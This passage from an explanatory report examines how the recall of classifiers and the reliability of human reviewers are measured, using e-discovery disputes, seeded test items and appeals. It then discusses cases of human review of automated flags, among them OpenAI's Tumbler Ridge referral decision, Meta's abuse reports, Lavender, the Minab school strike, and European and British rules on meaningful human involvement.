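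Elusion samples sometimes gave a lower recall than the wider test, as the original reviewers' sample did in category 4 and the second team's did in category 9. ACEDS lists five overestimates, of 16 to 36 percentage points, and no underestimates. Some of its numbers also differ from those of Harbison and colleagues. If the two lists are matched by their elusion results, ACEDS reports a recall of 69% for the wider test in category 3, while Harbison and colleagues report 88%. Using the higher figure reduces the overestimate from 20 points to one. Neither publication explains the difference. Harbison and colleagues also give no margins of error, and small samples could account for some of the larger differences in recall.

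Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial or legal interest in it. Grossman and Cormack built one of the tools. The insurer's administrators had already chosen that tool and needed evidence that an Irish court would accept, so the testing had a budget of around €3 million. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, works for the e-discovery company ILS and advised the plaintiffs in two of the lawsuits he cites. He says the unnamed tool is clearly Relativity's. Relativity benefits if courts accept the simple test that comes with its product, and it employs several of the people who wrote the article by Ahmadia and colleagues. Even so, that article recommends a single sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods.

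The researchers also describe a weakness in the comparison between the tools. Grossman and Cormack's tool shows reviewers a higher proportion of relevant documents, which seemed to make them more willing to mark a borderline document relevant. Part of the tool's advantage may therefore come from reviewers applying a looser standard.

American courts have moved towards the wider samples but have not settled on them. Grossman, as the court's special master in a 2018 antitrust case over chicken prices, wrote the order that set the sample sizes in the ACEDS example. In 2025 the judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices required the same approach because she worried that the defendant's elusion-only proposal would give "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". She was reluctant to impose the other side's method and stressed that the record before her was limited. But the court in *City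 of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) considered an elusion test useful for checking a production.

### Hiding where each item came from

If reviewers judge a sample more strictly because they know where it came from, the organisation can withhold that information. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is meaningful only if the people judging the sample are independent of the review being tested. They build blind judgements into the review itself so that its recall can be compared with the recall a full manual review would have achieved.

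A simple version for the invented stream would shuffle together 3,000 unflagged messages, 500 that reviewers had confirmed and 500 that they had dismissed. The reader would see no scores or earlier decisions. She couldn't raise the recall figure by being strict, because she wouldn't know how each message affected it. Reading all 4,000 messages would take 67 hours, compared with 50 for the unflagged messages alone.

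This sample would show that about half of the confirmed messages are irrelevant, and it would probably include two or three of the relevant ones that reviewers had dismissed. It would probably still include none of the 50 that the classifier missed. Blind reading removes a bias, but it doesn't change how the rule of three applies to those 3,000 unflagged messages.

### When the answer key is wrong

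So far the person reading the sample has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that she overlooks 10% of relevant messages and wrongly marks one irrelevant message in a thousand as relevant. If *e* is the true elusion rate, *m* her miss rate and *f* her rate of false finds, the rate she reports will on average be

apparent elusion rate = *e* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term comes to 45 messages across the unflagged pile and the second to 979. The team would conclude that the classifier had missed about 1,024 messages and had a recall of 48%, when its actual recall was 95%. A larger sample would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the bias.

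A tired reader would do well to make only one error in a thousand messages, but that is still about twenty times the rate the team is trying to measure. False finds take little work to correct, because a second reader has to check only the messages the first marked relevant, about three in a sample of 3,000. But checking only those biases the estimate downward, since nobody rereads the relevant messages that the first reader rejected. The second reader should also get some of the rejected messages, without being told which ones they are.

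A second reader helps less when the two readers disagree about what "relevant" means. In the Irish project, pairs of barristers with the same briefing agreed on between 56% and 97% of documents, depending on the category. Solicitors who knew the case in depth checked some of the work and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. Some disagreements were large. In one category, reviewers rated documents on a four-step scale, and their ratings were two or more steps apart on a fifth of the documents.

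Individual reviewers' standards of relevance also changed over time. Four barristers worked through one category at about the same pace, and as relevant documents ran out, three of them marked fewer and fewer as relevant. In the 39th batch, two of the three marked 15% and 3% as relevant, while the fourth marked 97%. He had gradually adopted a broader definition of relevance, although the correct one was in his briefing notes. If he had reviewed the validation sample, the tool would have appeared to miss many relevant documents.

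Published results for TAR methods are considerably higher than the limit some researchers have inferred from such disagreement. Ellen Voorhees, quoted in Cormack and Grossman (2017), put the practical limit at 65% recall and 65% precision in 2000, because that is how well people agree with one another. She reasoned that a program that copied one expert perfectly would still score only about 65% against another. Cormack and Grossman argue that both builders and testers should model human judgements as fallible instead of treating them as the truth.

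Harbison and colleagues conclude more modestly that recall is of some use for comparing two systems on the same documents but should not serve as a pass mark. That seems right for legal relevance, where the two sides often disagree about the definition itself, but it is less persuasive for cancer, where a biopsy can settle whether it is present.

### A second classifier, or a different kind of search

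A second classifier can go through all 979,070 unflagged messages instead of 3,000. If it performs as well as the first and makes independent errors, it will flag 47 or 48 of the 50 missed messages, along with about 19,580 irrelevant ones. Reading everything it flags would take about 327 hours, compared with 463 for the large random sample, and would find most of the missed messages instead of just estimating their number.

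Independence is a lot to assume. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines the same difficulty in software security, where one AI model may write a program and a related model may check it for flaws. His formula carries over to two classifiers:

chance that both miss = (first's miss rate × second's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two classifiers tend to miss the same items. It is zero when their errors are independent. At the error correlation discussed earlier for routing, they share 38 of their 50 misses.

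To measure the overlap, Ghanem proposes comparing the checker's miss rate on the first system's errors with its miss rate on planted errors unrelated to the first system. A ratio of 1 would mean the errors are independent. In this example, the second classifier misses 38 of the 50 messages the first one missed, or 76%, but only 5% of relevant messages in general, so the ratio is about 15.

Checks that use an entirely different method may do better on the cases they cover. For software, Ghanem points to fixed-rule analysers and mathematical proof. For messages, the equivalent might be a keyword search. Once a former employee has told the investigator about "the clip", the investigator can find all 50 messages in seconds. In *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), someone ran one more search term through the discarded documents, and the results cast doubt on the elusion test. A search like this can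 prove that a review missed something, but if it finds nothing, it shows only that those words are absent.

### Checking by language, group and source

High overall recall can hide poor recall for one group of messages. Suppose 50,000 of the million messages are in German, 100 of those are relevant, and 40 of the 50 misses are German. Recall is then 60% for German messages and nearly 99% for the rest, while overall recall is 95%.

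A random sample of 3,000 unflagged messages would contain only about 150 in German, with about a 12% chance that at least one of them is a relevant message the classifier missed. If the team spent the same 50 hours on German messages alone, it would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. But the team would first have to suspect that the classifier was missing German messages. Otherwise, it would have to repeat the check for each language, department and file type, which would soon take longer than the original review.

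Comparing volumes takes less work. Forrest suggests that the side receiving documents could use AI to look for gaps in the dates, for people with far fewer documents than similar colleagues, and for attachments and reports that other documents mention but nobody has handed over. It could also compare a company's documents with its public filings. An organisation could run the same checks on its own classifier. If the classifier flags none of the warehouse's 60,000 messages, somebody should read some of them. The warehouse may have had nothing to do with the part, or its staff may have had their own name for it.

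### Testing reviewers with seeded items

Reviewers miss things too, and the organisation can measure how often by planting messages with known answers in their queue. Airports test X-ray screeners in the same way. Software adds an image of a gun or knife to the scan of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she missed it.

There is good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

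Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found much the same among professionals, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

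Reading a message differs from searching a picture, so these rates may not carry over. But relevant messages are far rarer in an elusion sample than cancers were in either experiment. Only about one unflagged message in 19,600 is relevant, and a reviewer who has read 2,000 without finding one may not be very alert when one appears. Planting some relevant messages in the sample would test whether reviewers still notice them.

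It is less clear whether seeding also makes people better at the job. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several remedies that failed, but short practice periods with common targets and immediate feedback reduced misses. They attributed the misses to people becoming less willing to say "yes" rather than less able to tell targets from other objects. Practice that makes people more willing to say "yes" will therefore also produce more false alarms. This evidence supports regular practice sessions more strongly than scattering a few test items through the day.

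Planting enough test messages to measure each reviewer also changes the work. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted messages, her true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. Giving nine reviewers 100 each takes only 15 hours, but it raises the number of relevant messages in the queue from 950 to 1,850. Reviewers would then see one relevant message in 12 instead of one in 22, and might do better than they normally do. Spreading the test over several months would disturb the work less. The organisation must also remove the planted messages before anyone acts on them, or it may report a fictitious person to the police.

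A planted item can only test for something its author has thought of. Ghanem describes the final of a 2025 American government contest in which AI systems looked for security flaws in software. The organisers had planted 63 flaws and the systems found 54, so their recall on planted flaws was 86%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, but their recall on real flaws can't be calculated because nobody knows how many there were. Similarly, an investigator who has never heard of "the clip" won't write a test message about it, and her reviewers could score 100% on her tests while dismissing every real message that uses the name.

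### What appeals reveal

An organisation can also find errors through appeals, which it receives without drawing a sample. Someone whose post has disappeared can tell that it's gone and has a reason to complain. If each confirmed message in the invented stream led to action against its sender, and one in five of the 999 people wrongly affected appealed, the organisation would hear of about 200 mistakes.

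Almost no one would complain about the 145 relevant messages that the classifier passed or the reviewers dismissed, because their senders either got away with something or never knew that anyone was looking.

Appeals are also a biased sample of wrongful actions. If English speakers appeal 30% of wrong removals and German speakers appeal 5%, then 100 wrong removals in each language lead to 30 appeals in English and 5 in German, and the classifier looks six times as bad in English. A harder appeal form would reduce appeals in both languages and make the classifier look better. The share of appeals that succeed is a biased measure of accuracy too, because people with hopeless cases may appeal readily while others with good cases give up.

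Retraining a classifier on appeal decisions adds a further distortion, because appeals reveal items the classifier wrongly flagged but not items it missed. Over several rounds of retraining, the classifier will tend to flag less. Complaints will fall, which looks like progress, but recall may fall too.

In some fields, misses come to light because they harm someone. A user reports a threat that a platform left up. In the MASAI trial, the researchers could count interval cancers because they followed every woman for two years, whatever her scan had shown. A bank learns of some frauds from customers who have lost money. In a lawsuit, the other side has good reason to look for missing documents, though it usually sees only the ones it received. These reports arrive late, and they cover only harms that someone notices and can trace to an item the classifier passed over.

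## Decisions about people that follow from a flag

After review, the invented stream contains 1,854 confirmed messages, 999 of them irrelevant, and no one has yet faced any consequences. Suppose the company's rule is to report an employee to the safety regulator if he knew about the fault before the recall and concealed it. A confirmed message shows only that he wrote about the part. Before he is reported, someone has to compare the evidence with the rule, and someone with the authority to report him has to decide to do so.

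The classifier's finding, the reviewer's reading, the written criterion and the authority to act can each fail while the other three are sound. A better classifier, for example, would not help an employee who is judged by a bad criterion.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

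O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the police should know. OpenAI found that she had broken the rules and banned her in June 2025. It did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

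The classifier therefore found this account, and people reviewed it. The dispute is over what OpenAI required before it would contact the police. Someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot the target, the weapon or the date, so OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. According to OpenAI, then, a different criterion would have reversed the decision without any change to the classifier.

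O'Leary wrote that work with outside experts on the criteria had begun several months before her letter, which she sent 16 days after the shooting. OpenAI may therefore have loosened its rule while there was still time to report the account. She did not say when the new criteria took effect, or whether anyone reread accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old ones. Those accounts would have been obvious ones to recheck, since reviewers had already found violations in them.

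British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, gives a different account of the reviewers' part. According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the lawsuit claims that human reviewers advised the company to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that heeding them could have prevented the shooting. O'Leary's letter doesn't separate the reviewers' opinion from the company's decision. The province's allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger and lacked the authority to act on it, so more time or training would have changed nothing.

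Detection did fail once, when OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed a second account that Van Rootselaar had opened. The company found that account only after her name became public. O'Leary does not describe what the account contained, so it is unclear whether finding it sooner would have helped.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the authorities. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports 30 lawsuits by witnesses, which British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributed to OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. The province's attorney general says the company has refused to hand over the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and OpenAI has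 asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner is examining how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies could influence behaviour, so this inquiry may not settle the referral question either. Until the conversations are public, outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have found that they met the old threshold.

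A looser criterion also has drawbacks, because most people who write violent things to a chatbot will never attack anyone. Suppose reviewers confirm 10,000 violent accounts a year, and five of those users go on to attack someone.

| Invented criterion | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Others among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 2 | 198 |
| Loose | 3,000 | 4 | 2,996 |

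The loose criterion adds two attackers and 2,798 other people. It is the better choice if failing to report an attacker is at least 1,400 times as bad as reporting someone harmless. Many people would accept that ratio after a school shooting. But the police can't stop every attack they hear about, and if they could stop only half, the ratio would double to about 2,800. A police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can also go badly. O'Leary doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI's reviewers read or refer, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers.

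### Meta's tips and the warrant question

OpenAI chose its own threshold for contacting the police, but American law sets the threshold for reporting child sexual abuse material. A platform that becomes aware of apparent material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The center received 32 million reports in 2022, more than 27 million of them from Meta's platforms, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*.

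In February 2026, American child-abuse investigators testified that many of Meta's tips were unusable. Meta defended its cooperation with law enforcement. "Unusable" could mean that the image is legal, that the report doesn't help to identify anyone, or that the police can't lawfully open the file. Only the first is a classifier's error. The Decoder's summary of a *Guardian* investigation describes the other two problems. Automated reports often lack the details investigators need to get a warrant, and getting one can take days or weeks.

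The warrant requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrict private companies. If a company's employee has already looked at a file, the police can generally look at the same file without a warrant, because they see nothing the employee hadn't already seen. The question is whether the same rule applies when only software has matched the file.

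In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that an investigator needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no one at Google had viewed. The software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images by their hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, and Google reported them. The investigator viewed the attachments without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain search warrants. The court ruled that he had gone further than Google because he learned what the images showed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had reached the opposite result in similar cases, so whether an investigator needs a warrant depends partly on where the investigation takes place.

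A hash match is stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because it means the file is almost certainly a copy of an image someone has already examined. A court that requires a warrant after a hash match would probably also require one when a classifier flags a new image.

Human review can therefore make a report more useful to the police even when it doesn't make it more accurate. An employee who opened every file for two seconds and approved them all might satisfy the rule about private searches. Spending a minute on each of the 27 million reports would take 450,000 hours a year, or about 225 full-time employees. Meta could afford that, though those employees would spend their working days looking at abuse. Some reports contain several files and would take longer, while employees had already viewed others. Meta's move to AI moderation could increase the number of reports that no employee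 has seen.

### Lavender

In April 2024, two Israeli outlets, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, published testimony from six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. The officers said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the military used the list to choose people to bomb. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day, with no role beyond "a stamp of approval". According to the article, the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man.

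The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that military directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

Part of the denial is compatible with the testimony, because a directive can require an independent examination and an officer in a hurry can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The two sides contradict each other more directly on whether the system itself judged who was a militant. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file would help show how long the examinations took, but no such records are public.

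The officers also said the military approved wide use of the list after a sample was found to be 90% accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 men were wrongly listed. That estimate is rough because it depends on how the checkers decided who belonged to an armed group. Checking a target's sex might reveal that a woman had picked up a militant's phone, but not that the system had wrongly listed a man.

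According to the testimony, the military also widened its criterion after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, treating men in Hamas's armed wing as potential targets regardless of rank. In earlier wars, officers had discussed whether someone was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser had signed off. One officer defended relying on AI for junior militants, saying they didn't justify more staff time in wartime. Widening the criterion was a human decision, and it would have exposed far more people to attack even if the list had contained no errors.

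### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its report by mid-October. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Many newspapers have repeated the officials' account, but that isn't independent confirmation.

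In that account, the first mistake was an outdated entry in the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes satellite images from 2017 that show walls separating the school from the compound, and images from 2018 that show a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. People reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

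The military used Palantir's Maven to prepare the strikes, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

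This resembles automation bias, but nobody has established that a classifier made an error. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the reporting doesn't show that AI independently chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. A targeting team can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because American databases didn't record that the embassy had moved.

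Speed may have left fewer chances to catch the mistake. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped shorten work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir later added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter said it had already found some anomalies. Such a tool might have caught the Minab error if it could read the 2019 note or compare the database entry with newer images.

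The published official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If that is correct, the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, and the failure was in identifying the building. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) writes that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

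Under the mission's reasoning, the attacker has the duty to verify a target, whatever software supplied it. The laws of war require the attacker to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. A commander who approves a thousand targets in a day therefore can't meet that duty just by approving them. How much checking was feasible is debatable, though this attack opened the war, and the evidence about the school was years old.

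### What European and British law requires

Civilian law is more specific about human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can still make such decisions where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Police work falls under a separate directive with a similar rule.

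An organisation could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "approve". European data-protection regulators anticipated this in guidance they adopted in 2018. Under that guidance, routinely applying a machine's output without any actual influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

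In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the scoring company wouldn't have to under Article 22 of the GDPR.

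Suppose a bank employee approves 99% of the score's recommendations. Before this judgment, SCHUFA could have argued that she made the decisions. Now her approval rate is evidence that the bank draws strongly on the score, which makes the score itself the decision. The judgment concerned a score from a separate company, so it is less certain to apply to a classifier that a bank runs itself, although the regulators' guidance still would. An applicant who demands human intervention may get another employee who approves nearly every recommendation.

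Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those for credit scoring, so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. The employee who approves nearly everything could be working with a compliant system, since she has an override button and has read the warning about automation bias. Her employer would breach the Act if it had denied her the training or authority to use that button, but the Act sets no minimum for how many errors she must catch.

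For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each approve 99% of matches at random would still pass about 98% of the wrong matches.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a system like Lavender or Maven in those roles even after the new dates.

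The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The law now permits most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

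A British bank whose employee approves nearly everything may therefore have to treat its decisions as automated, but it can usually keep making them with these safeguards. This gives the bank less reason to employ a token reviewer, but leaves applicants with more of the work of noticing mistakes and complaining.

### When approving nearly everything is right

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. Suppose 990 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are correct. A reviewer who rejects exactly the ten wrong ones approves 99%, but so does a reviewer who rejects ten at random and probably lets all ten wrong ones through.

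In the invented stream, where only 4.5% of flags are correct, a reviewer with a 99% approval rate would approve about 19,780 wrong flags. An approval rate therefore means little until someone has measured the system's precision on the same kind of case. Even then, the two reviewers of the 1,000 recommendations would look identical.

Seeded items, here deliberately wrong recommendations, would distinguish the two. None of the European or British provisions described here requires such a test, but a regulator could ask for one when an organisation claims its human involvement is meaningful.

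### Secrecy in intelligence work

Outsiders can rarely make such a request of an intelligence agency. On 3 November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, its research on how these agencies use AI, with a focus on the UK. The group concludes that they appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can likely map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The agencies do this almost entirely in secret. The UK exempts its agencies from many of the rules it makes for others, and Privacy International concludes that they use AI with few guardrails.

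The evidence for secrecy is stronger than the evidence for missing safeguards. The public knows about the NSA's courier classifier only because someone leaked the slides. Privacy International had to work from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements, which would seldom reveal an internal rule that worked well. British agencies also answer to a judicial commissioner who can inspect their work. But an outsider can't verify that these safeguards catch a reviewer who approves everything.

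Secrecy also weakens appeals, because someone on a surveillance list may never find out that he is on it, whereas a loan applicant knows that the bank refused her. In the UK, a person who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. If the tribunal doesn't rule in his favour, it normally won't tell him whether the agencies were watching him.
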